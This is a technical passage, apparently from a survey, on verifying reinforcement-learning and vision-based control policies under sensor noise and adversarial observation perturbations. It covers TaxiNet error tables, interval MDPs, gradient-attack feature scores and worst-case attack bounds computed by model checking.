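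Bacci and Parker tested sticky actions with this same probability of 0.2 on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The states in these tasks are real numbers, so a checker cannot visit them one at a time. MOSAIC divides the state space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output over each box. If the bounds don't settle whether the network always takes a particular action in a box, MOSAIC splits the box and recomputes the bounds. The boxes become the states of an MDP, and the maximum probability of failure in the MDP is an upper bound on the true probability.

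The results cover only seven time steps, yet the pendulum needed about 160,000 abstract states. The upper bound was zero for part of the starting region, so no combination of sticky actions could make the pendulum fail there within seven steps. Elsewhere the bound may be far too high, and the method computes no lower bound to check it against. Gross and Spieker avoid this problem by requiring discrete states, but someone then has to choose the discretisation. MOSAIC's splitting step would also close the gaps in a grid of real-valued readings.

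### Error rates measured on a vision network

The noise formula requires values for O(o | s). For a fuel gauge, these could come from a test bench. For a neural network that estimates the state from camera images, they can come from its confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Developers usually produce this matrix anyway.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps airplanes on the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, it estimates the airplane's distance from the line and its heading. The team sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images. In 7,035 of these, the airplane was heading straight along the taxiway. TaxiNet classified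 4,748 of them correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right. When the true heading is straight, the probabilities of reading it as straight, left and right are therefore 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

A short list of rules turns the two estimates into a steering command. With perfect estimates, an airplane that is on the line and heading straight would continue straight. With the measured probabilities in the published PRISM code, the command is randomised as in the noise formula, and the same airplane continues straight with a probability of 61%, turns right with 27% and turns left with 12%. The 61% includes 4.5 percentage points from cases where TaxiNet's position and heading estimates are both wrong but the errors cancel.

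PRISM then computes the probability that the airplane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The model combines separate tables for distance and heading, as if the two errors were independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise.

They also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on these was higher, at 76% for the heading compared with 70% without the guard. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard lowered the computed error probabilities, and the system hardly ever gave up. With ten attempts, as in the published code, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This figure is unreliable because it assumes that each new picture is an independent draw, although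 the airplane photographs the same piece of taxiway in the same light each time.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that lighting made a large difference. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, they split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but in only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate error table for each condition, this time counting both errors jointly, and computed the probability that the airplane strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The results are the worst case over all starting distributions in which the airplane is on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

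| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn anew at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of the older method, which pools all the images and in effect switches the light on or off at random at every step. This result is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for darkness. The error in the overall average is much smaller. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images are dark, so if the light stayed constant during each run, the average risk would be at most about 0.33. As with the cart's bent needle, treating a lasting error as if it were drawn again at every step has a limited effect on the average but hides the conditions under which the system is dangerous.

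The light may also change in an unpredictable order, and Watson and colleagues prove a general bound for this case. They look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, the probability of an error during one stretch of driving is at most ε under each condition. If no error occurs, the system ends the stretch with a distribution in the same set. The probability of an error over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of the conditions. This bound can overestimate the probability of an error, and it covers only the conditions for which somebody has collected images.

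### Uncertainty in the measured rates

The rates in a confusion matrix are estimated from a sample, so they can be wrong. Suppose a technician tests the cart's gauge 20 times with 1 unit in the tank, and the gauge reads 2 in one of those tests. The estimated error rate is 5%, which gives a risk of 0.07 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.073. But a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.1% to 24.9%, so the risk could be from 0.070 to 0.085.

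Errors that never occurred in the sample are a bigger problem. The airplane was far to the left in 398 images, and TaxiNet never placed it on the right in any of them. The model therefore gives this error a probability of zero. But 398 images without this error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, and this is the error that would steer the airplane off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their results but left out transitions missing from their data. Their tool also could not complete the analysis for horizons longer than four steps within two hours.

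Later work includes the uncertainty in the model. In an interval MDP, each transition probability may take any value between two limits, and the checker finds the lowest and highest probability of the property over all permitted values. PRISM and Storm can both do this. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval MDP for a car that has to brake for an obstacle. It sorts the distances to the obstacle into bins and computes a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. All the intervals have to contain the true detection rates, so each one needs a higher confidence level than the final result. With 100 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs 99.95%.

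A confidence interval covers only the average rate in its bin. In a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection probability falls from 95% at 5 metres to 18% at 50 metres, and from 62% to 38% between 30 and 40 metres. With enough data, the interval for the 30 to 40 metre bin shrinks to a narrow band around 50%, which excludes the true probabilities at both ends of the bin. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

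With this correction, the computed range contained the simulated safety probability for every bin width tested, whereas without it the range did so only for very narrow bins. However, this test favours the method, because the true detection probability followed a logistic curve and the correction fits a curve of the same type. The paper also reports conservative results with a real object detector in a driving simulator, where the true curve is unknown.

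The steering in TaxiNet and the braking in this car follow fixed rules. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines measured perception errors with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its example is the mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to build up momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A vision network estimates the car's position from an image, and a trained Q-network chooses the throttle. Position, speed and estimation error are real numbers, so the method divides them into boxes and computes confidence intervals for the errors in each box.

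The published algorithm works out where the car can go from a box by querying the policy only at the box's corners. If the network takes a different action somewhere in the middle, the model can omit it, and the computed bound may then be too optimistic. Searching the whole box, as MOSAIC does, would avoid this problem but requires analysing the network's internals.

When the system moves to a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new images there, work out which error rates are plausible given the new data, and compute how much of this plausible range lies within the old intervals. They do this separately for every box of true states and report the median. They say the median reliably separates familiar environments from changed ones. But it can stay high even if the errors have become much worse in a third of the boxes, and those may be the ones where a misreading leads to a crash.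 The lowest value over all boxes is a stricter measure and the one their formal guarantee covers, but it is often too low because some boxes contain very few images.

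## Scoring a given attack on one input at a time

An attacker chooses false readings for their effect on the policy, unlike a dirty lens, which produces them regardless of their effect. In their taxi study, Gross and colleagues score a given attack on a single feature by its property impact, the absolute change it makes to the probability of a property. The analyst fixes the attack method in advance and doesn't search for the most harmful one, which limits what the score can show.

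### The gradient attack on one feature

The recipe is the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues developed it in 2015 for classifiers, and Huang and colleagues applied it to trained policies in 2017. It needs a loss J(θ, s, a), where θ stands for the network's weights and a for the action the policy takes in the true state s. The loss is low while the network clearly prefers a, and it rises as that preference weakens. For networks that estimate a value Q for every action, Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses

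J = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T) − Q(s, a)/T,

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is a positive constant. The gradient of J with respect to the state shows, for each feature, whether a higher or a lower reading would weaken the preference for a. The attack moves every feature by ε in that direction:

δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a)).

The one-feature version changes only the feature fᵢ:

δᵢ(s) = s + ε · sign(∂J/∂fᵢ) · eᵢ,

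where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The attack ignores how steep the gradient is and always moves the feature by the full ε. If the gradient is exactly zero, the feature keeps its true value.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reports that this attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. For images, where an attack may change thousands of pixels at once, this takes far less computation than trying every possible change. The difference is very small for a single integer feature with ε = 1, which has only three readings to try. The lower memory use matters more here. A fixed attack leaves no choices in the model, so it is still a Markov chain, and Gross and colleagues point out that this allows larger environments than a model that contains every possible false reading.

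The attacker has to know the network's weights to compute the gradient. The scoring method doesn't require this knowledge, because any other attack could replace the gradient-based one, but it does require the MDP.

### From the attack to a score

To score a feature, the tool builds the policy's Markov chain twice, once with true readings and once with δᵢ(s) as the observation. For the second chain, it queries the policy twice in every state, because the attack uses the policy's normal action to change the reading. The score is |r − r_adv|, where r and r_adv are the property's probabilities on the first and second chains.

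The value r is the same for every feature, so the tool only has to rebuild the attacked chain for each one. The attacker then attacks the deployed policy through the feature with the highest score, and a developer could use the same ranking to decide which sensor to protect first. The COOL-MC repository has a `feature_sensitivity_analysis` script for this.

The gradient depends on the whole state, so the attack may raise a fuel reading of 5 when a passenger is on board and lower it when the taxi is empty. A remapping, by contrast, replaces a given fuel level with the same number every time.

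The taxi has ten features: its fuel level, its own two coordinates, two coordinates each for the passenger's location and destination, whether a passenger is on board, how many jobs the taxi has finished, and whether it is done (`done`). Attacking `done` with ε = 1 raised from 0 to 0.19 the probability that the taxi drives around forever with one job finished and a passenger on board. If `done` is a yes/no flag, as its name suggests, an attack with ε = 1 either reverses it or pushes it outside its range.

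Another property describes a taxi that visits the gas station, leaves again and runs out of fuel before it finishes a single job. Its probability without an attack was also 0, and attacks on single features could raise it. The scores for this property differed between ε = 1 and ε = 2, so a ranking of the features holds only for one property and one value of ε.

### Sampling the loss of reward instead

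*Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map* (Chan, Wang and Yeung, 2020) introduced the idea of ranking features by how much damage an attack on them can do. The method runs the policy for several episodes while a gradient attack alters one group of features at every step, and records how far the total reward drops. It then repeats this for every other group. For an image, the groups are the positions of a window that slides across the pixels, and the smallest window covers a single pixel. The resulting map is static because the attacker computes it once, before the real attack, and then keeps attacking the group with the largest drop.

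The reward map needs only a simulator, so it also works when nobody has written down an MDP or the model would be too large to check. However, it has sampling error, and quite different failures can produce the same reward total. Gross and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the sampled reward with the computed probability that a property holds.

Gross and colleagues compared the two methods on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their simplified version has fewer pixels and keeps the chicken in the middle column. An episode ends when the chicken reaches the other side, which earns one point, or when a car hits it. The expected total reward therefore equals P(F crossed), and the two methods should agree except for sampling error. Without an attack, the trained policy always crossed. They attacked each pixel with ε = 1, used 300 samples per pixel for the reward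 map, and scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1. In both maps, the pixels with the most impact lay on the chicken's path, as Chan and colleagues had also found.

This comparison is a useful but weak check that the new score works as intended. It relies on visual inspection of one policy in one game, and the scaling removes any difference in the overall level of the two maps. The maps should differ in small effects, which sampling can miss. If an attack on some pixel made the chicken fail in 1% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 samples contained no failure. The problem is worse when the policy already fails sometimes. For example, 300 runs of the cart would be too few to distinguish a risk of 0.07 from one of 0.06.

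Freeway may also be an easy case for sampling. Korkmaz collected states from ten episodes of several Atari games and computed the direction in pixel space along which a policy's decisions were least stable. She then repeated this, with nothing changed, on a second set of states from the same policy. The second direction captured 99% of the instability in the first set for Freeway, 84% for BankHeist and 49% for Pong. These percentages don't measure loss of reward, but they suggest that in some games a few episodes are not enough to identify which pixels a policy is sensitive to.

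### The cart under a gradient attack

The cart's policy is a plain rule without weights, so suppose a small network has learned it, with Q(drive) − Q(refuel) equal to the fuel reading minus 1.5. It drives at 2 or 3 and refuels at 0 or 1, as before. Where the network prefers to drive, a lower reading weakens that preference, so the attack lowers the reading. Where it prefers to refuel, the attack raises it. With ε = 1:

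| True fuel | Normal action | Attacked reading | Action under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | drive | 2 | drive |
| 2 | drive | 1 | refuel |
| 1 | refuel | 2 | drive |
| 0 | refuel | 1 | refuel |

The attack reverses every decision that a one-unit error can reverse. With 2 units left before the second job, the cart now refuels, and its risk in that state falls from 0.1 to 0. With 1 unit left it now drives, and its risk there rises from 0 to 0.3. The total is

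P(F stranded) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06.

The property impact is |0.07 − 0.06| = 0.01, which makes the policy look as if it barely reacts to its fuel gauge. But an attacker who left the gauge alone at 2 and raised it only at 1 would add 0.06 to the risk, bringing it to 0.13. The gradient attack can't be selective in this way because its loss measures only how strongly the network prefers its normal action, not whether the other action would be safer or more dangerous. The model checker accounts for long-term consequences only after the attack has set all the readings, so they affect which feature scores highest but not how the attack changes that feature.

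The absolute value adds a second problem, since it hides that the attack made the cart safer. Here is how the same attack scores on three properties when ε is 1 and when it is 2:

| Property | True readings | Attack with ε = 1 | Score | Attack with ε = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(F stranded) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 |
| P(F done) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.93 |
| P(F≤2 done) | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.63 |

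With ε = 2, the cart refuels forever, as it does when its gauge reads two units too low. The score for being stranded is then seven times higher than with ε = 1, although the risk of being stranded is 0. Someone who reads only this score would mistake the larger error for a serious safety problem.

Publishing r_adv next to r, or the signed difference between them, solves the second problem without extra computation. Adding two simple attacks, one that always raises the reading by ε and one that always lowers it by ε, helps with the first. On the cart with ε = 1, these attacks give risks of 0.13 and 0, so they uncover more than the gradient attack, and they don't need the network's weights. They can also fail, because a constant shift cannot raise the reading in one state and lower it in another.

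### Why a score of zero does not show robustness

The harmful and helpful effects of an attack can also cancel exactly. Suppose each job used 1 unit of fuel with probability 0.7, 2 units with 0.21 and 3 units with 0.09. With true readings, the risk would be 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. Under the gradient attack, it would be 0.21 × 0.3, which is also 0.063. The fuel gauge would then score 0, even though an attack that raised only the reading of 1 would double the risk to 0.126. The job count would also score 0, but correctly, because the policy ignores it.

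The gradient may also point the wrong way, because it describes the network only very close to the true reading. The attack changes the reading by a whole unit, and the network's ranking of the actions may reverse over that distance. If the gradient at 1 pointed downwards, the attacked reading would be 0 and the cart would still refuel. On the original cart, this failure would raise the score from 0.01 to 0.07, because the harmful decision would no longer offset the helpful one. A higher score doesn't mean that the attack worked better.

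Scoring inputs one at a time also misses the effect of attacking several together. Suppose the cart had three fuel gauges and its policy used the median reading. No attack on a single gauge could change any decision, so each gauge would score 0, but an attack on two of them could raise the risk to 0.13.

A simulated robot arm with two cameras shows a similar effect. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed adversarial patches, image patterns designed to mislead the network, in the view of the policy controlling the arm. On a set of ten long tasks, the policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts without an attack. A patch in the main camera's view lowered this to 68.4%, and one in the wrist camera's view lowered it to 48.2%. With patches in both views, the policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts. The joint loss of 83 percentage points is larger than the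 sum of the two single losses, 25 and 45 points.

Gross and colleagues call a zero score "a weak statement about robustness", because other methods can produce different false readings within the same ε. A positive score is firmer evidence because it comes from an actual attack, so the worst attack on that feature within the same ε must shift the probability at least as far, in one direction or the other. Finding that worst attack requires a model that leaves the choice of reading open.

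An input can also score low even when the policy relies on it heavily. If the cart measured its fuel in hundredths of a unit, an error of one hundredth would rarely move the reading past the point where the policy switches, so the gauge would score close to 0 even though the policy based every decision on it. Feature pruning, an alternative score that removes an input from the network, comes closer to measuring this kind of reliance.

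### Retraining against the attack

The score can be used to find the weakest input, and the policy can then be trained to withstand attacks on it. Gross and colleagues took a taxi policy that had already trained for 60,000 episodes and trained it for another 5,000 while the gradient attack altered the `done` feature. For the property in which the taxi drives around forever, the score of `done` fell from 0.19 to 0, but the scores of all the other features were 1 afterwards. If the retrained taxi still behaves well with true readings, an attack on any one of these other features, even a coordinate of the destination, is certain to make it drive around forever, which the training was supposed to prevent.

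The policy may have learned to ignore `done` and get the same information from other features, such as the job count. That would explain a higher score for the job count, but it doesn't really explain a score of 1 for all nine of these features, which looks more like general damage to the policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Gross and colleagues don't describe a control run with 5,000 extra episodes but no attack, and all their training runs used the same random seed.

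For the retrained policy, they also report only the scores, not the probabilities r and r_adv used to compute them. A taxi that drove around forever with or without the attack on `done` would also get a score of 0 for that feature. The scores of 1 would then mean that attacks on the other features stopped it from driving around forever. This seems unlikely, but reporting the retrained policy's unattacked probability would have ruled it out.

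Nobody seems to have repeated the test feature by feature in 2025 or 2026, but several later results are relevant. Korkmaz found in 2024 that state-of-the-art robust training on Atari games produced "disjoint unstable directions" that fluctuated far more over time than those of ordinary policies. This would be consistent with a weakness that moves from one input to another. However, an unstable direction shows only where a decision can easily change, not how much more likely a failure becomes.

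The robot experiments give less reason to worry that training against an attack moves the weakness from one input to another. Zhang and colleagues report that training against the patches raised success on the long tasks from 68.4% to 86.8% with patches in the main camera's view, from 48.2% to 90.8% with patches in the wrist camera's view, and from 10% to 85.2% with patches in both. Success with patches in both views fell back to 43.8% when the attacker optimised new patches against the retrained policy, so scoring a defence with old patches can make it look much better than it is. The gradient attack in the taxi experiment shouldn't have this problem, as long as the tool recomputes the gradient from the retrained network.

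Resistance to one kind of attack carried over poorly to another. On a different robot model and another set of tasks, a patch attack and an attack on the network's attention each reduced the original policy's success rate to 0%. Training against the patches raised it to 60.4% under the patch attack but only 2.8% under the attention attack. A second training method reached 74.6% under the patch attack and 73% under the attention attack, so the choice of method probably matters a great deal. Neither method created a new weakness, because the original policy already failed completely under both attacks.

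Training against one kind of error can, however, weaken a network against others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports this for networks that process images. Training on distortions from JPEG compression did the most harm to robustness against other distortions, while training on fine-striped Gabor filter patterns improved it against several other kinds. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the strength of the attack during training, and the resulting policies withstood a wider range of error sizes than policies trained with a fixed strength. The taxi's extra training used a single feature, and neither result shows what would happen to its other nine. Finding out would require retraining with several seeds, with and without the attack, and computing both probabilities for every feature before and after.

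## Finding the worst possible attack and proving a bound

A gradient attack produces only one set of false readings, so another attack within the same ε may do far more damage. To find the most damaging one, Gross and colleagues leave the choice of reading open in the model and use the model checker to select the worst readings. The resulting probability is an upper bound for attacks on that feature, and the selected readings show how an attacker could reach it.

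### A model that contains every attack

The analyst picks one feature fᵢ and a perturbation bound ε. The tool then builds a model, starting from the initial state s₀:

1. In each state s, list every observation in which fᵢ lies within ε of its true value and all other features are correct. This list includes the true observation.
2. Query the policy on every observation in the list and collect the resulting actions in a set Ω(s).
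3. Add the successors of every action in Ω(s) to the model, and repeat from step 1 for each new state.
4. When no new states appear, compute Pmax if the attacker wants to raise the property's probability, or Pmin if the attacker wants to lower it.
5. Subtract the probability for true readings. The absolute difference is the largest possible impact.
6. In each state, look up the action that led to the optimal value, and choose a reading that makes the policy take this action. Together, these readings are the worst attack.

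Ω is a permissive policy, like the one for a coarse sensor, but its groups of readings overlap. With ε = 1, a true 1 can appear as a 2 and a true 2 as a 3, but a true 1 cannot appear as a 3.

Gross and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has five states, numbered 0 to 4. With true readings, the policy never reaches state 2. With ε = 1, Pmax is 1, and the extracted attack uses a single false reading, giving the policy a 2 when the model is in state 1.

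They call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a property if

|P* − P| ≤ α,

where P is the probability with true readings and P* is Pmax or Pmin, depending on the attacker's aim. The threshold α is the largest change the operator is willing to accept.

This bound covers every attack on the feature within ε, including attacks not yet invented. At each step, the policy receives one of the listed observations and responds with an action from Ω(s). An attack is therefore one way of choosing actions in the model, and Pmax is the maximum over all such ways, including those that use memory or chance. The bound is also tight, because every action in Ω(s) comes from a reading that an attacker could show. Reaching the bound may require knowing the true state at every step, so an attacker who knows less may do less damage.

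### The cart under its worst attack

For the delivery cart, the first two steps give the following actions. Readings stay between 0 and 3, the range of the gauge.

| True state (fuel, jobs finished) | Readings with ε = 1 | Possible actions | Readings with ε = 2 | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2, 3 | drive | 1, 2, 3 | drive, refuel |
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | drive, refuel | 0, 1, 2, 3 | drive, refuel |
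| (1, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | drive, refuel | 0, 1, 2, 3 | drive, refuel |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | refuel | 0, 1, 2 | drive, refuel |
| (3, 1) | 2, 3 | drive | 1, 2, 3 | drive, refuel |

With ε = 1, an attacker can influence the cart only when it has 1 or 2 units left before the second job. Driving is the riskier action at both levels, so

Pmax(F stranded) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.13.

The attack leaves the reading correct at 2 units but changes it to 2 when only 1 unit is left. This raises the risk by 0.06, so the cart is (1, 0.06)-robust against attackers who want to strand it. The gradient attack lowered the risk by 0.01. Pmin(F stranded) is 0, so errors in the reading can also lower the risk by as much as 0.07.

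The method also shows whether a zero score means that a feature has no effect or that its effects cancel. In the variant of the cart where the helpful and harmful effects of the gradient attack cancelled, the worst-case check finds the attack that doubles the risk to 0.126. For the job count, which the policy ignores, Ω(s) contains a single action in every state, so Pmax and Pmin are both 0.07. This proves that no misreading of the job count can change the risk.

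With ε = 2, both actions are possible in every state. An attacker who wants to strand the cart can make it drive every time, which raises the risk to 0.23. An attacker who wants to stop the deliveries can show a 1 whenever the tank is full, so that the cart refuels forever and P(F done) falls to 0, although the cart is never stranded. This was impossible with ε = 1, where Pmin(F done) was 0.87. No single attacker can cause both worst cases for ε = 2. These worst cases are also the same as the limits for the MDP without any policy, because once errors can trigger every action in every state, the result describes only the environment.

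Refuelling forever also complicates step 6. For the attacker who wants to strand the cart, driving from the initial state has a value of 0.23. Refuelling there returns the cart to the same state, so it has the same value and both actions look optimal. But an attacker who always chose to refuel there would keep the cart in that state forever. When several actions have the same value, a tool that extracts the attack must choose one that eventually leads towards the target.

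### The 2022 experiments

Gross and colleagues compared the worst attack with two gradient attacks, one on a single feature and one on the whole observation. They tested one trained policy in each of four small environments. In collision avoidance, an agent moves around a grid with two moving obstacles. In the smart grid, a controller balances renewable and non-renewable power, and in the stock market, a trader tries to avoid bankruptcy. The last three columns show absolute changes in the property's probability.

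| Environment | Feature | ε | Property | Worst attack on the feature | Gradient attack on the feature | Gradient attack on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | `done` | 1 | Drives around forever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | `done` | 1 | Drives around forever without a passenger | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | fuel | 2 | Runs out of fuel | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | y-coordinate | 2 | Runs out of fuel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
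| Taxi | x-coordinate | 1 | Runs out of fuel before finishing a job (two formulas) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision avoidance | x-coordinate of obstacle 1 | 1 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Smart grid | non-renewable power | 1 | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock market | selling price | 1 | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The stock market is the clearest example of why a low score under the gradient attack proves little about robustness. When limited to a one-unit error in the selling price, the gradient attack changes the probability of bankruptcy by only 0.08, while the worst attack within the same limit changes it by 0.81. Only the second row of the table proves robustness, since no one-unit error in `done` can make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger.

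The third row is labelled `pass_empty`. The paper prints this label for two properties, running out of fuel with a passenger on board and running out without one, but its text explains the label as the case with a passenger. Gross and colleagues say that single-feature attacks work better on properties like this, where the policy still has to make some correct decisions. The taxi must first find and pick up a passenger, which it may never do if every input is wrong. That would explain how attacking fuel alone can have an impact of 0.25 when attacking all ten features has none.

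In two rows, the attack on the whole observation has more impact than the "worst" attack. This is possible because it can move every feature by ε, while the "worst" attack can change only one feature. In the smart grid, the limit of 0.95 applies to errors in the non-renewable power reading and does not cover an attacker who also falsifies the consumption reading. For the cart with three fuel gauges, the check would test each gauge separately, so it would not cover an attack on several gauges at once.

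The unattacked probabilities for these two rows appear to be misprints, probably ten times too high. Both the longer preprint and the published conference paper give 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout. But subtracting the listed impact from the listed maximum gives about 0.01 for a collision (0.87 − 0.86) and about 0.02 for a blackout (0.97 − 0.95). The table also lists an impact of 0.98 for the attack on the whole smart grid observation, which is impossible if the unattacked probability is 0.2, since the probability could then rise by at most 0.8. The misprint affects comparisons of relative risk, because an increase to 0.87 is a factor of 87 from 0.01 but less than 9 from 0.1.

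The worst-case check took between 2 and 65 seconds on a laptop. For the feature `done`, it took 9 seconds, while the gradient attack took 20. There is little reason to settle for a gradient attack on models this small.

The experiments don't show how fragile well-trained policies usually are, because they cover only one policy per environment, and at least one of those policies may have been poor. The smart grid policy's best average reward during training was about −1,000, which is also the penalty for a single blackout. Random actions during training may explain some of that low reward.

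### Attacks that need a clock or a memory

For a plain "eventually" property, the worst attack can be a fixed table with one false reading for each true state. If the property has a step bound, the attacker may also need to know how many steps are left.

Suppose that in half of the cart's runs, the depot gate opens one step late, before the first job. An attacker can change the fuel reading by one unit and wants the cart to miss a deadline of three steps. If the gate opened on time, two steps remain after the first job, enough to refuel and still finish. The attacker does best by making the cart drive with 1 or 2 units of fuel, because it may get stranded. If the gate opened late, only one step remains and any stop at the pump makes the cart miss the deadline, so the attacker wants the cart to refuel in those same states.

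When its readings are true, the cart meets the deadline with probability 0.78. An attacker with a clock can lower this probability to 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.435. The best attack without a clock makes the cart refuel after the first job in every run, which lowers the probability only to 0.5.

Model checkers compute step-bounded probabilities backwards from the deadline, making a separate choice for each number of remaining steps. Pmax and Pmin therefore cover attackers whose choices depend on how many steps are left. But Gross and colleagues describe extracting one false reading per state. For their collision and blackout properties, both limited to 100 steps, an attack that always uses the same reading in a given state may not achieve the maximum probability that the checker computes. Adding a step counter to the state solves this, but can make the model up to 100 times larger.

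An attacker may need a different kind of memory when a formula nests one temporal operator inside another. In one of the taxi properties, the taxi has to visit the gas station, leave again and then run out of fuel before it finishes a job. An attacker may want to steer it towards the station before the visit and away from it afterwards. The taxi can be in the same cell with the same amount of fuel in both phases, so the attacker can't choose the right false reading from the state alone. A checker for such formulas adds a small automaton that tracks how much of the formula the run has already satisfied, and the attacker needs the same record.

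The policy may also have a memory, which Kraske and colleagues represent as a finite set of nodes, each with its own action and rules for moving to another node. They prove that an attacker whose errors may depend on the whole history can do no better than one who tracks only the policy's current node and the true state and action. Their algorithm for this case runs in polynomial time. If the error has to stay the same throughout the run, the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

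A fixed error is harder to analyse than the more powerful attacker because it ties together decisions at different points of a run, so an algorithm cannot optimise each of them separately. For the bent needle on the cart's gauge, the worst-case MDP therefore gives a valid upper bound, but it may exceed the exact value, which can only be found by searching over whole remappings.

### The cost of attacking several features

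A complete check would let the attacker change all the features at once. If n features can each be wrong by up to ε, the number of observations to test in each state is

(2ε + 1)ⁿ,

slightly fewer where a feature is near the end of its range. For the taxi's ten features and ε = 1, the 59,049 policy queries per state could add up to 506 million over all 8,576 states of the full MDP. Attacking one feature would take about 26,000. With ε = 2, ten features give almost 9.8 million observations per state, and the 47 features of the sepsis policy give about 2.7 × 10²² even with ε = 1.

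Storing the policy's outputs reduces the number of queries, because neighbouring states share many of the same false observations. The tool can also stop querying in a state once every available action has appeared, but to prove that an attacker cannot trigger some action, it has to check every false observation for that state. The attack model grows much more slowly than the number of queries. The policy has the same few actions however many false observations the attacker can choose from, so the model never becomes larger than the full MDP.

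Another way to avoid the queries is to analyse the network directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, which passes intervals of possible inputs through the network's layers to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the value of each action. An analyst who also had upper limits could rule out any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit.

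The remaining actions would include all of Ω(s) and perhaps some that no reading can trigger. Pmax would then still be a safe upper bound, although possibly too high. An attack extracted from the model might not work on the real policy, so an analyst would have to test it there.

### Attacks on reward, and attackers that learn

The idea of turning false readings into choices in an MDP is older than the taxi study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial MDP. It adds a set B(s) to an ordinary MDP, containing the states that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. The policy acts on the false state, and the environment moves on from the true one. For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected reward that an attacker can cause satisfies

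V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Replacing the reward with an "eventually" property gives

x(s) = max over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

with x = 1 in the target states and x = 0 in states from which the target is unreachable under any attack. For a deterministic policy, these are the equations behind the worst-case check.

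Without a discount, the equations can have more than one solution. In the cart with ε = 2, refuelling at the start only requires x(3, 0) to be at least x(3, 0), so any value from 0.23 to 1 would satisfy the equation for the initial state. The correct probability is the smallest solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution when γ is below 1.

In their equation, the attacker chooses the reading, but a stochastic policy still draws its action at random. Suppose the cart's policy drove with probability 0.5 at a reading of 2 and otherwise behaved as before. With ε = 1, showing a 2 when 1 unit is left would create a risk of 0.15 in that state, and Pmax would be 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.10. A tool that collected every action with a positive probability would let the attacker choose driving outright and return 0.13, which is a valid upper bound but higher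 than the true maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids solving for the worst attack. The largest loss of reward is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted false reading makes to the policy's action probabilities. This change is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy switches completely to other actions. For a deterministic policy, even one reversed decision counts as a change of 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then 19,802 times the largest single reward. The total discounted reward can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is useless as a safety guarantee for such a policy. The paper uses it mainly to justify a training penalty that discourages large changes in the action probabilities.

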